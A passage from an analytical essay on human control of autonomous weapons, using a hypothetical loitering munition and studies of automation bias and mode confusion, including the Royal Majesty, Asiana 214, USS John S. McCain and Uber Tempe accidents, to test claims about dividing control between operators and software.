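| False alerts | 9 | 9.75 |
| Approved strikes on military vehicles | 17.1 | 4.3 |
| Approved strikes on civilian vehicles | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Share of approvals that are wrong | 14% | 41% |
| Military vehicles the operator never sees | 2 | 0.5 |

The share of approvals that are wrong has almost tripled, although the targeting subsystem has not changed. The number of wrong approvals has hardly risen, because the two areas contain nearly the same number of civilian vehicles, but the number of correct approvals has fallen by three quarters. If the crew kept searching areas like the second until it had made ten strikes, about four would hit civilian vehicles, compared with between one and two in areas like the first.

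Errors have passed between subsystems in real air-defence accidents, but in this example there is no error to pass on. The aircraft is where its instructions allow it to be, and the software is equally accurate in both places.

Receiving only flagged pictures affects the operator's judgment in a way that P2 rules out. A defender of P2 could answer that the operator looks at the same kinds of picture with the same skill, which is true of each picture considered alone. But how confident anyone should be that a truck-like object is a military truck depends partly on how many military trucks are in the area. A person who had flown the aircraft and searched by eye might have noticed that almost everything in the second area was civilian, and become more doubtful. An operator who receives only flagged pictures has little chance to notice this.

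The change could affect whether the strikes are lawful under Norway's standard, which requires that a target be more likely lawful than not. In the second area, 59 per cent of approved vehicles are still military, but if only 3 of the 200 vehicles were military, more than half the approved strikes would be on civilian vehicles. The operator's approval rates would be the same in all three cases.

The operator can reject a false alert but can't correct the software's failure to detect two military vehicles in the first area, because they never appear on the screen. One of the missed vehicles might be standing alone in a field while a flagged one is parked beside a clinic. The operator would have preferred to target the vehicle in the field, but the software has removed that choice without anybody noticing.

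The example keeps the operator's approval rates constant, but a real operator who saw many false alerts might become more careful, or might start approving alerts faster to keep up.

### Designing for dependence

If the functions affect one another, designers can try to make the dependence visible and manageable. This is the aim of coactive design, which Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues developed for teams of people and robots after criticising levels of automation for leaving out coordination. Designers break the work into small tasks and ask who can perform each one, who could help, and what each party would need from the other. Sometimes one party can't do the task without the other. Sometimes it could manage alone but would do better with help. The design then has to give each party three abilities:

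- It can observe the other's state and what the other knows about the task. The operator sees which ground the munition has searched, from what angle, and what it has discarded.
- It can predict what the other will do well enough to plan around it. The operator knows where the aircraft will fly next and when it would begin a dive.
- It can direct the other. The operator can ask for a second look from above or exclude a road from the search, and the software can draw the operator's attention to a part of the picture it can't classify.

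These abilities would have helped with the ambulance filmed from the side, since the operator could have asked for another view. They would also help in the second area. Suppose the display showed that few military vehicles were there, and the operator became stricter, approving 85 per cent of correct alerts and 10 per cent of false ones. About 20 per cent of approvals would then be wrong, instead of 41 per cent, but the operator would also reject a few more correct alerts.

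Some experimental support comes from research on adaptive automation, in which tasks move between a person and a machine during the work. Jessica Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, combined 35 studies and found that adaptive automation improved performance by about 0.35 standard deviations and measures of safety by about 0.30, compared with fixed automation or manual work. It worked best when people could see what the machine was doing and why, and could quickly override it. When the machine reassigned tasks in ways people didn't expect, they sometimes failed to take over when they needed to. The studies covered varied industrial and military tasks, so the averages are weak evidence about approving a strike. But the conditions for success are close to the requirements of coactive design.

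Coactive design is difficult to use in weapons because it requires more communication. An operator who monitors the search area, compares discarded candidates and asks for new camera angles needs several minutes and a link that isn't jammed. Coactive design can therefore restore much of the operator's judgment, but it gives up some of the advantages that led designers to divide the autonomy.

### When isolation works

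Designers can also try to cut the dependence, and in some systems this has worked well. Fitts gives the example of railways, which long ago left moving traffic to people and gave watching for collisions mainly to automatic machines. The 1951 report recommended the same for air traffic control, with equipment that would prevent anyone from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space.

The railway division works for reasons that don't hold everywhere. Signalling equipment can detect a train on a stretch of track without relying on what the dispatcher believes. The rule that two trains may not occupy the same stretch is exact, so a machine can apply it without judgment. If a reading is uncertain, the equipment can stop the trains, which is usually safe.

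Engineers can isolate a weapon's functions in comparable ways, such as with a strict interface that limits what one subsystem may pass to another. For instance, the navigation system could report the estimated error in its position, and the search could stop if the error grew too large. This works for faults that engineers can specify in advance, but it would not help with the second area, where every message between the subsystems would be correct.

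A fixed search area does address that problem. If people have surveyed the first area and the munition can't leave it, navigation can't change the mix of vehicles it encounters, but vehicles can still come and go. If 15 of the 20 military vehicles drove away and 15 civilian ones arrived, 41 per cent of approvals would be wrong. The mix therefore has to stay close to what it was when somebody last checked.

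Limits also don't guarantee that everything within them is a proper target. Schraagen notes that operators of ship-defence guns set a minimum and maximum speed and angle of approach, and that the guns will destroy friendly targets within those ranges. The limits are useful because few harmless objects fly at a ship the way a missile does, but similar limits would be less useful on a road, where many harmless vehicles resemble military ones.

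An additional check can make a large difference if its mistakes are independent of the others. Suppose a second sensor examines every flagged vehicle before the operator does, and passes 90 per cent of the military vehicles and 10 per cent of the civilian ones. If its mistakes are unrelated to those of the search software and the operator, the share of approvals that are wrong in the second area falls from 41 to about 7 per cent. If it misreads the same features as the software and passes every flagged civilian vehicle, the share rises slightly, to 43 per cent, because the check now removes only military vehicles. Two programs trained on similar pictures and using the same camera could easily be closer to the second case. An operator who sees only that camera's picture isn't a fully independent check either.

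An automated function is easiest to isolate when it has little influence on the evidence behind the decision. If a commander has studied a bridge and ordered an attack on it, a weapon whose autopilot takes a longer route may arrive late, but it still attacks the bridge the commander assessed. P2 is close to true for that weapon, as long as nothing important changes at the bridge during the flight. P2 is much weaker for the loitering munition, because the flight and the search produce nearly everything the operator knows about the truck. To defend P2 there, designers would have to test the complete weapon in areas with different mixes of vehicles and restrict its use to areas where the share of wrong approvals stayed acceptably low.

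## How people decide when machines do the earlier steps

The example with the two search areas assumed that the munition's operator approved strikes on 30 per cent of the civilian vehicles the software had flagged. P3 depends on the actual rate. If operators have the information, time and power to refuse, they should refuse most of the wrong flags. Psychologists have studied how well people judge after a machine has done the earlier steps, though most of their subjects were students and few of the studies involved weapons.

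### A review of 18 experiments

The 2014 review by Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues pooled 18 experiments and supports Wickens's model of automation. The reviewers searched databases, journals and conference proceedings from 1990 onwards and asked colleagues for unpublished reports. They kept only experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation.

Within each experiment, they ranked the designs by Wickens's degree of automation, with doing the task by hand at the bottom. They then ranked the same designs by participants' results. For example, if participants did significantly better with one design than with two others, that design came first and the other two tied. Finally, they calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if a score always rises with automation, −1 if it always falls, and near 0 if there is no consistent trend.

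| What the experimenters measured | Experiments | Average tau | Effect of more automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 | Better in 12, no trend in 3, worse in 1 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 | Worse in 5, little or no trend in 3, better in 1 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 | Lower in 6, no trend in 4, higher in 2 |
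| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 | Lower in 5, no trend in 4, higher in 2 |

The average benefit while the automation worked is the only strong and consistent result. The other averages are weaker, and the one for workload narrowly missed statistical significance. Rankings also leave out the size of an effect, so a slight delay counts as much as a disaster, and an experiment too small to detect a real effect counts as showing none. Within those limits, the reviewers found no degree of automation below which the benefits came without risk.

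### The step from analysis to action

The reviewers also looked for conditions that made the trade-off worse. Six of the experiments compared automation that only gathers or analyses information with automation that also helps to choose an action. In these six, tau for performance was 0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it broke down. The reviewers suggest that people who choose actions themselves stay more aware of the situation and therefore cope better when they have to take over. If breakdowns are a serious concern, they advise keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions.

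This is the strongest experimental support for dividing a weapon's autonomy between analysis and decision, but the evidence is thin. Only two of the six experiments have a result for performance after a breakdown, with taus of −0.82 and −1. The same three researchers ran both experiments, and two of them also worked on the review. In one of these experiments, awareness did not fall as automation increased, which is hard to reconcile with the proposed explanation. The reviewers found the pattern in an extra analysis after the main one, so other researchers would need to confirm it with new data.

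Even if the finding holds, it favours a different munition from the one in the example. A munition that draws boxes around vehicles on live video and leaves the operator to pick one stops at analysis. The example munition has already chosen an action when it proposes a strike on a particular truck for the operator to approve. The operator's approval comes after the step where the reviewers think the risk rises.

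Search software that keeps working but labels an ambulance a military truck is more dangerous in a weapon than software that stops working, because the crew can hold fire when it stops. The review's figures for breakdowns cover only people who had to go back to doing the task by hand, so they leave out such errors.

### When the advice is wrong

In 1990, Crocoll and Coury tested the effect of wrong advice in a simulated air-defence task. Participants identified aircraft and decided whether to engage them. Some received an automated identification of each aircraft, others received a recommended action, and a third group received both. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens summarised the results in their 2000 paper on stages of automation. The two kinds of advice helped equally when they were right, but wrong recommendations did much more harm than wrong identifications. Someone who learns only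 that an aircraft is hostile still has to decide what to do, and may look again first. The munition's operator gets both kinds of advice at once, in a label that identifies the truck and a request to approve the strike.

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman published a similar experiment in 2007, in which 18 participants in a simulated command post chose which friendly unit should attack which enemy unit. One version of the software listed the possible pairings with the information needed to compare them. Three others ranked the pairings: one showed the full list, one the best few, and one only the best. The software was right 80 per cent of the time in one condition and 60 per cent in the other.

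Correct advice made decisions faster. With the less reliable software, wrong advice reduced accuracy in every version. With the more reliable software, wrong advice reduced accuracy more in all three ranked versions, including the full ranked list, than in the version that only gave information. This supports Sharkey's worry that hurried operators will take the top entry. It also suggests that improving a munition's search software could make its remaining mistakes harder to catch, though there might still be fewer wrong strikes overall because the software would make fewer mistakes.

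The same thing has happened with professionals. In 2001 Sarter and Schroeder tested commercial pilots in a flight simulator, with displays meant to help them deal with ice on the aircraft. Pilots performed better with accurate displays than with no display, but worse with inaccurate ones, particularly displays that gave instructions instead of describing the ice.

Li, Wickens and colleagues (2014) had 36 participants steer a robotic arm in a simulated space task. Software recommended camera views and helped to control the arm's path, and the experimenters varied the stage at which it helped. In some runs the path control failed, and in others a separate hazard-avoidance system failed. Automating later stages improved performance and reduced workload when everything worked, but caused severe problems when something failed. Li and colleagues concluded that designers should prefer a middle stage.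 The hazard system's failure resembles a case in which the munition's software gives no sign that people are standing near the truck, because in both the operator may take the lack of a warning to mean that all is well.

People do sometimes catch a machine's mistakes. In the flight simulation described earlier, Hancock made the automation choose the wrong weapon for the last target of each automated run. When the computer also released the weapon, the pilots overlooked its mistake only once. But they knew someone would ask them afterwards how many targets the system had destroyed correctly. Their targets were also easy to recognise, whereas an operator who has waited three hours for a blurred picture of a truck has a much harder job.

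### Tests with professional crews

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that the trade-off holds in complex workplaces, partly because awareness rose with automation among the nuclear operators they tested. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports that experiment in full. Crews worked either manually or with one of three degrees of help from software that guided them through procedures. Workload did not fall as the model predicted, and the crews handled failures no worse with more automation. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

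The reply came from Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. "Lumberjack effect" is their name for the trade-off, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. They raised five objections:

- The software never failed. A valve in the plant did, and software that helps crews to manage faults might well help them with a stuck valve.
- The test of awareness asked which readings were important, and not what the readings were. A crew can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.
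- The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare the benefits of automation with its costs.
- There were only eight crews for each order of conditions, perhaps too few to detect a difference.
- The crews' own ratings did suggest that they felt more out of touch as automation increased, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave those ratings little weight.

For weapons, the objection about the valve is the most important. The experiment shows how crews handle problems in the plant when their software works correctly. An equivalent test of the munition would have the truck do something unexpected while the software still labelled it correctly, so it would not show whether operators notice a wrong label.

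The objections weaken Jamieson and Skraaning's evidence, but they don't show that the trade-off exists among experts. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for complex work. Other nuclear research suggests there is a trade-off. Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based procedures for emergencies in nuclear plants, and found that more automation improved performance and reduced workload but lowered awareness. Sarter and Schroeder's pilots were also professionals, but Jamieson and Skraaning's table of studies with non-students lists that experiment only as a case where automation helped, because the table has no column for wrong advice.

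Training might also help crews do better than the participants in these experiments. The 2014 reviewers noted that none of the 18 experiments had exposed participants to an automation failure during training, although earlier research had found that such exposure affects how people use automation. An army could easily include wrong labels in its operators' training.

### Measuring automation bias

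An operator who approves most of the software's suggestions is not necessarily biased, since most of them may be right. Approving many wrong suggestions does not prove bias either, because the pictures may be too poor for anyone to tell which suggestions are wrong.

Suppose testers collect 100 pictures of vehicles that the software has labelled as military trucks, but 20 of the vehicles are civilian. One group of operators sees the pictures with the labels, and a similar group sees them without. If the first group approves 12 of the 20 civilian vehicles and the second approves 4, the labels have caused 8 wrong approvals. If both groups approve 12, the labels have made no difference, and the operators need better pictures or more time. P3 fails in both cases, but warning operators not to trust the software too much might help in the first and would do little in the second.

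Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied deference to AI on a much larger scale. To test preregistered hypotheses, they gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task in a national security setting, with advice from either a person or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little more, and levelled off among those who knew the most. People's decisions also depended on the difficulty of the task and on whether the experimenters had described the adviser as highly competent.

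If soldiers behave the same way, a short introduction to AI could make them more likely to defer to it. But Horowitz and Kahn measured what people already knew rather than teaching them, so other differences between the groups might explain the pattern. The effect of describing an adviser as competent is easier to apply, since what a manufacturer or commander tells operators about the software may change how closely they check it.

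In May 2025, researchers gave a similar survey experiment to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public in nine countries. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the study suggests training to reduce automation bias "could be effective", but he said the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The comparison can't isolate the effect of training, since cadets also differ from the public in age, education and career choice. The experiment used a hypothetical military scenario, without the fear, fatigue or responsibility of a real attack.

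Experience does not reliably protect people either. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites research in which less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI's reading of a mammogram, but also a study in which experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss a problem that the automation had not flagged. Experience may help people recognise bad advice but also make them less watchful when the machine gives none.

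People can also trust a machine too little. *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, a laboratory study from 2001, examined both too much and too little trust in an aid that was right about 90, 75 or 60 per cent of the time. The background to the study was two systems that let soldiers send a signal to a possible target and treat a returned signal as the mark of a friend. A soldier who ignores a returned signal may attack a friend. If no signal comes back, the target may be an enemy or a civilian without the equipment, so a soldier who relies too heavily on the lack of a signal may attack a civilian.

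Software may also be more or less reliable in the field than in these experiments. In the example with two search areas, 67 per cent of alerts were correct in the first area, near the bottom of the range that experimenters have tested, but only 32 per cent were correct in the second. An operator who had learned how far to trust the software in the first area would trust it too much in the second, even without any general bias towards machines.

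### Drivers as a comparison

Researchers have studied drivers much more than weapon operators. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants. The studies compared driving by hand with partial automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed while the driver must keep watching. Nineteen took place on real roads and the rest in simulators.

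Partial automation gave drivers less to do by hand but made no significant difference to their mental workload. They looked away from the road more and were more likely to do other things, such as use their phones. This casts some doubt on the hope that automating a munition's flight will free its operator to concentrate on the target.

Some individual studies suggest that attention gets worse with time. In one simulator study, drivers using automation reacted more slowly to a test signal after 40 minutes. In a 160-minute experiment on real roads, reaction times increased faster with automation than without it, although the overall averages did not differ.

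Drivers who look away do not always miss what is important. In one of the simulator studies, drivers with and without automation were equally good at looking towards potential hazards. In another, drivers with automation spent more time looking at cues to what other traffic was about to do. Automation can even improve awareness, according to *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022). This has happened when drivers had a reason to stay attentive, probably because the car had freed some of their attention. Hancock's pilots, who expected a question about the targets, may have done well for the same reason.

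Driving resembles only part of a munition operator's work. The car keeps going unless the driver intervenes, whereas the example munition waits for approval, so a lapse of attention alone does not lead to an attack. But when the request arrives, an operator who was not paying attention may know little about the truck's surroundings and has to catch up in the time the weapon allows.

Operators might also lose the ability to pick out targets by eye if software always does it for them. De Winter and colleagues found little experimental evidence that automation erodes skills in this way. A proper test would require some people to give up the automation for a long period while others kept using it, which is hard to arrange.

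Trained crews know more about military vehicles than students do, and they are held accountable for their mistakes. They also use the same equipment for much longer. In two of the driving studies that Vasta and Biondi reviewed, drivers who had experience with the automation gave more attention to other tasks while it was on. Students using software for the first time may therefore check it more carefully than soldiers who have seen it work correctly for months.

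## Mode confusion in aircraft, ships and cars

An operator who checks every picture carefully can still be wrong about what the munition will do next. But according to P4, the person who holds the critical functions knows what the machine is doing at each moment. Pilots, ships' officers and drivers have shared control with automated subsystems for decades, and accident investigators have reconstructed what some of them believed at the time of the accident.

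### Modes and mistaken beliefs

A mode is a setting that determines how a machine behaves and how it responds to its controls. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) describes mode confusion as a mismatch between the mode a system is in and the mode its operator assumes it is in.

In January 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed into a mountainside as it approached Strasbourg. Its pilots meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees but entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet a minute, and the two settings looked almost the same on the display. *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, cites the crash as a good example of mode confusion.

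*Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter from a book on human error, argues that mode errors require both a user who loses track of the mode and a machine that responds differently to the same input in different modes, so they are not simply human error or machine failure.

Early automated machines changed mode only when an operator commanded it. Modern autopilots also change mode by themselves, such as when the aircraft nears a chosen altitude, so a pilot can lose track of the mode without touching anything. Sarter, in *Investigating Mode Errors on Automated Flight Decks*, dates the first reports of mode errors in modern cockpits to the late 1980s and attributes the errors to poor feedback and pilots' inadequate understanding of the automation, among other causes. When researchers had 20 airline pilots abort a take-off in a simulator, 65 per cent did not realise that the automatic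 throttle was controlling the engines. Only four handled the automation entirely correctly, and one of them was following the standard procedure without understanding what the automation was doing.

In mode confusion, the operator is wrong about what the munition is doing or how it will respond to a command, even though the munition works as designed and the operator may judge the picture well. Equipment failure and automation bias are different problems that could lead to the same wrong strike. An example of equipment failure is a broken radio on the munition that never receives the operator's order to abort. An example of automation bias is an operator who knows that the munition is waiting for an answer and approves a strike on an ambulance because the label reads "military truck".

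### Comparing the machine with the operator's belief

Rushby formalizes mode confusion by describing both the machine and the operator's belief about it as state machines. A state machine is a list of states with rules that give the next state after each input. An input can be a command from the operator or an event, such as reaching an altitude. If m is the machine's actual mode, b is the mode the operator believes it is in, and x is an input, then the machine follows the rule m → f(m, x) and the belief follows b → g(b, x). Initially, m and b are equal. If some sequence of inputs makes them differ, the design allows mode confusion.

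Suppose the munition's targeting subsystem has two modes. In "ask" mode it must get approval before it attacks. In "approved" mode it has approval and attacks when it has a clear view. The operator has learned most of the rules but wrongly expects an approval to lapse when the search moves to another field.

| Input | What the munition does | What the operator expects |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Enters "approved" | Enters "approved" |
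| Move the search | Stays in its current mode | Enters "ask" |
| Cancel | Enters "ask" | Enters "ask" |

Two modes give four possible pairs of actual and believed mode. If both columns start at "ask", three of these pairs can occur, and one is a mismatch that takes only two inputs to reach. The operator approves a strike on the truck, the truck disappears among some trees, and the operator moves the search to the next field. The operator now expects a new request, but the munition is still in "approved" mode and may attack the first match it finds there. No part has broken, and the operator has looked carefully at every picture the munition sent. Cancelling the approval whenever the search moves would remove the mismatch, because the two columns would then be identical.

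Rushby applied this method to a surprise that occurred in a NASA simulator study. Pilots of the MD-88 airliner can arm a "capture" function, which makes the aircraft level off at a chosen altitude. Close to that altitude, the autopilot enters a levelling-off mode and disarms the capture function. In the study, a captain cleared to climb to 5,000 feet happened to adjust the rate of climb a tenth of a second after this change. The adjustment ended the levelling-off, and because the capture function was already off, the aircraft kept climbing. The captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," and levelled off at about 5,500 feet. The function had in fact armed and then disarmed, but the only sign of this was that a short label had disappeared from a display.

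Rushby assumed that the pilot believes the capture function stays armed until the aircraft reaches its target altitude. A program that tried every sequence of inputs found the captain's surprise in 0.24 seconds. Rushby then tested a repair that two other researchers had proposed, but it created a new surprise, because telling the autopilot to hold its current altitude now disarmed the capture function. Correcting that exposed a third mismatch, when the pilot pressed the capture button again during the levelling-off. After another change, the program found no mismatch in any state the design could reach.

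In such a model, the pilot's belief is an assumption about what a reasonable pilot might think, so the method can find designs that could confuse pilots but cannot measure how often real pilots are confused. Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann, whose work Rushby cites, have described an autopilot in which pilots could not accurately predict the effects of some of their actions.

### How modes multiply

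The two-mode example covers one subsystem. If navigation, sensing and targeting each have four modes, the munition can be in 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations of modes. From each combination, any one of the three subsystems can switch to any of its three other modes, so there are nine possible changes per combination and 576 in total. Adding a fifth mode to each subsystem would raise the number of combinations to 125.

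If the subsystems did not affect one another, an operator would need to know only the three settings and would not have to think about all 64 combinations. The combinations matter when the effect of one mode depends on another. On the MD-88, adjusting the rate of climb was harmless while the capture function was armed, but removed the limit on the climb once the function was no longer armed. In the munition, an active approval has a different effect when the camera is tracking the truck than when it is searching a new field. So the dependence between functions that weakens P2 also makes P4 harder to satisfy.

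Flemisch, Herzberger and colleagues warn in *Beyond Levels of Automation* (2024) that users can distinguish only a limited number of modes and often understand a machine much less well than its engineers do. They add that mode confusion, long familiar in aviation, has now appeared in cars and trucks.

### The Royal Majesty, 1995

The NTSB investigated all four accidents described here. In the earliest, the cruise ship Royal Majesty was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard. A GPS receiver supplied the ship's position, an autopilot used it to steer along a programmed route, and a radar screen displayed it on a map. The officers supervised this equipment, plotted the ship's position every hour and kept a lookout.

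About an hour after departure, the cable to the GPS antenna came apart. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the position from the ship's heading and speed without allowing for the sideways push of wind and current. It chirped for one second, displayed "DR" and "SOL" in small characters, and marked its data as invalid. The autopilot came from another manufacturer, whose engineers expected a GPS receiver to send only satellite positions, so they had not programmed the autopilot to read that mark. The autopilot compared the GPS position with its own estimate and would have sounded a loud alarm if the two had differed by more than 200 metres. But both now used the same compass and speed readings, so they always agreed.

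The officers believed they were looking at satellite positions. They knew what the two symbols meant and had seen them on earlier voyages, but all testified that they had not noticed them on this one. The receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where they worked. Earlier problems with the signal had usually set off the loud alarm, so its silence reassured them. The hourly plots did not reveal the mistake because the officers took the positions from the same receiver. By coincidence, a buoy marking a wreck then appeared on the radar just where the chief officer expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. Later the second officer failed to find the next buoy but told the captain that he had seen it. He also took no action when lookouts reported unexpected lights and then discoloured water ahead.

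The ship ran aground near Nantucket Island after more than 33 hours of dead reckoning, about 17 miles from where the officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The NTSB concluded that the officers were, "for all intents and purposes, sailing the map display". It blamed their overreliance on the automation, the cruise line's failure to train them, the design of the bridge equipment, and the second officer's failure to respond to the warning signs.

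This was mode confusion, although an equipment failure started it and overreliance prolonged it. Satellite navigation and dead reckoning were both normal modes of the receiver, and the officers were wrong about which one it was in. Degani points out in *The Grounding of the Royal Majesty* that the same mismatch existed between the receiver and the autopilot, which handled dead-reckoning data as if the receiver were still in satellite mode. A weapon whose subsystems come from different manufacturers could have this problem too. Its operator might read the main screen correctly and still be wrong, because the screen relies on a subsystem that has changed mode.

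### Asiana Flight 214, 2013

Three pilots were in the cockpit of a Boeing 777 as it approached San Francisco. The pilot flying was responsible for the descent, with help from the autopilot, and an automatic throttle could adjust the engines to maintain speed.

To descend faster, the pilot selected an autopilot mode called "flight level change". The aircraft was below the altitude set in the autopilot, so it began to climb instead. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which put the automatic throttle into a mode called "hold", in which it does not control speed. According to the NTSB, none of the three pilots noted the change. KQED reported that the airline later told investigators the crew had reasonably believed the automatic throttle would keep the aircraft flying fast enough.

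The aircraft slowed down too much, came in too low and hit a sea wall in front of the runway. Three people died and nearly 200 were injured. The Christian Science Monitor's *NTSB: Asiana pilots to blame for crash in San Francisco* reported that the NTSB blamed the pilots' mismanagement of the approach, including their confusion about the throttle. The board also found that the throttle's complexity and Boeing's training materials had contributed. Asiana argued that the throttle should have maintained the speed even in "hold" mode. American and European regulators had already warned Boeing about the problem.

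Asiana had an interest in blaming the design, but its account of what the crew believed fits the board's finding that they were confused. This is the clearest case of mode confusion among the four, because nothing had broken and one of the crew's own actions caused the mode change. In Rushby's terms, pulling back the levers changed the actual mode but not the mode the crew believed was active. Noticing the word "hold" would have helped only a pilot who knew what it meant for the speed. The pilots could also have caught the problem from the airspeed, which was on their displays throughout, but they did not monitor it effectively.

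### USS John S. McCain, 2017

On the American destroyer John S. McCain, one helmsman was controlling both steering and engines as the ship entered busy waters near Singapore. The captain saw the helmsman struggling and ordered a second sailor, at the next console, to take over the engines.

The consoles had touchscreens, and the steering was in a backup manual mode that let one console take control without any action at the other. While transferring control of the engines, the sailors unintentionally transferred the steering as well. The rudder moved to its central position, and the ship started turning left. The controls for the two propellers were also no longer linked. When the captain ordered the ship to slow down, the second sailor at first slowed only the left propeller, which made the ship turn further left.

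The helmsman believed the steering had failed and reported this to the bridge. The steering was working, but the crew did not realise that the next console now controlled it. About three minutes later the destroyer collided with the tanker Alnic MC, and ten sailors died. In its 2019 report, the NTSB attributed the collision to the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. It named the crew's loss of awareness and the backup steering mode as contributing factors, and found that the touchscreen design had made errors more likely.

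The crew was mistaken about who controlled the steering. This meets the formal definition of mode confusion if "steering at the first console" and "steering at the second console" count as two modes. But only divided control can produce this kind of mode confusion, because the crew misunderstood the division itself. The captain had split the work to relieve an overloaded sailor, which is also a reason for dividing the work of a munition's operator. Two operators who can pass a munition between them could make the same mistake if each believed that the other would answer the munition's request, or that only the other could cancel an approval.

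### The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018

In Tempe, Arizona, Uber was testing a car that steered, accelerated and braked by itself. An operator in the driver's seat had to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Uber disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking whenever the test system was driving, to prevent the two from interfering with each other.

The test system detected Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road, 5.6 seconds before the impact. It variously labelled her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, the system discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict where she was going. It identified an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber's engineers had programmed it to wait one second before braking in such cases, to avoid reacting to false alarms.

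The operator knew that the car was driving itself, but had been looking at a phone for much of the trip and looked up too late. The car hit Herzberg at about 39 miles an hour and killed her. In its 2019 report, the NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators poorly and lacking measures against their complacency.

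The operator was right about the mode, so this was not mode confusion. The fault lay in how Uber had divided the work, leaving emergency braking to a person who had little to do for long periods and got almost no warning from the software. P4 still failed, because the operator did not know that the car had detected somebody in the road and was not slowing down. Knowing a machine's mode is therefore only part of knowing what it is doing. The munition's operator might know that it is in "ask" mode but not that the software has been switching its label for the same vehicle between "truck" and "ambulance".

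### Accidents that automation prevented

Accident reports leave out the flights on which automation prevented a crash. Autopilots don't get tired, and they hold a course more precisely than people can. Christopher Hart of the NTSB said at the agency's hearing on the Asiana crash that automation had made aviation safer, but that its complexity had also created problems designers never anticipated, FlightGlobal reported.

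Four accidents can't show how common mode confusion is, because they leave out the times when people lost track of a mode and nothing happened. Simulator studies come closer, because researchers can record every crew, not just the ones that crash. The MD-88 captain was flying a realistic mission in a study of 22 airline crews. But the study of 20 pilots used a flight designed to expose gaps in their knowledge, and most of the problems arose in rare and hurried situations, so its figures probably exaggerate how often pilots are confused on an ordinary day.

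The safety record is a good reason to automate aircraft, but it does not support P4. Flying can become safer on average even if pilots sometimes don't know which mode the aircraft is in. That trade-off could be acceptable to someone who wants human control of weapons only because it might reduce wrongful deaths, but not to someone who thinks a person must make each decision to kill, because a person who is wrong about the mode may not be making that decision at all. Pilots also often have time to correct their mistakes. The MD-88 captain noticed the mistake as the aircraft passed 5,000 feet and corrected it, but a weapon's operator may learn that an old approval was still active only after the weapon has exploded.

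### Clearer displays and fewer modes

After the Royal Majesty ran aground, the NTSB recommended alarms that continue until somebody silences them, clear warnings when position data become invalid, and autopilots that compare positions from independent receivers. The ship carried a second navigation receiver, which used radio signals from land and showed the correct position at the site of the grounding. The board concluded that an automatic comparison of the two receivers, with an alarm, might have prevented the accident.

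According to ISHN's *Crew errors caused crash of Asiana Flight 214 in San Francisco*, the recommendations after the crash included a review of the throttle's design, better training, more practice in flying by hand, and an alert for when an aircraft is too slow and too low for its situation. Such an alert does not depend on the pilots' knowledge of the modes, because it responds to the aircraft's speed and height. A munition could similarly warn its operator before every dive, whatever mode the operator believed it was in.

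Rushby tested a display remedy by adding a light to the model to show whether the capture function was armed. The model also included a forgetful pilot, whose belief could flip at random. No action had a surprising result as long as this simulated pilot checked the light before each one. Real crews may not check so reliably. On the Royal Majesty, a display showed the actual mode for more than 33 hours and nobody noticed. Better displays did help people in the air traffic control experiments described earlier, but those displays showed aircraft altitudes, not the automation's mode.

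Fewer modes would leave people with less to notice. Flemisch and colleagues advise designers not to turn every technically possible level of automation into a mode. Pilots already rely on a few familiar modes and ignore the rest, which works until an unusual situation forces them into a mode they rarely use. Removing a mode is therefore safer than expecting people to avoid it. The US Navy also chose a simpler design after the John S. McCain collision, when it decided to replace the touchscreen throttles on its destroyers with physical levers, whose position sailors can see and feel.

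Designers can look for confusing modes before they build anything. Byrnes and Sturton (2019), in *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, used a method like Rushby's on a system with a human driver and found 52 mode changes that broke at least one of their rules for keeping the driver informed. This is evidence that the method finds design faults, but it would take experiments with people to show that fixing them reduces drivers' mistakes.

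The munition's designers could limit the targeting subsystem to two modes, make approvals lapse whenever the search moves, and require the operator to acknowledge every change. P4 would then be plausible while the radio link worked. When jamming cuts the link, no display can show the operator which mode the munition is in. The operator can then rely only on a rule learned in advance, such as that the munition finishes an attack it has already begun and otherwise flies home. A simpler rule makes the operator more likely to be right about what the munition is doing.

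## Air-defence accidents with a person in the firing decision

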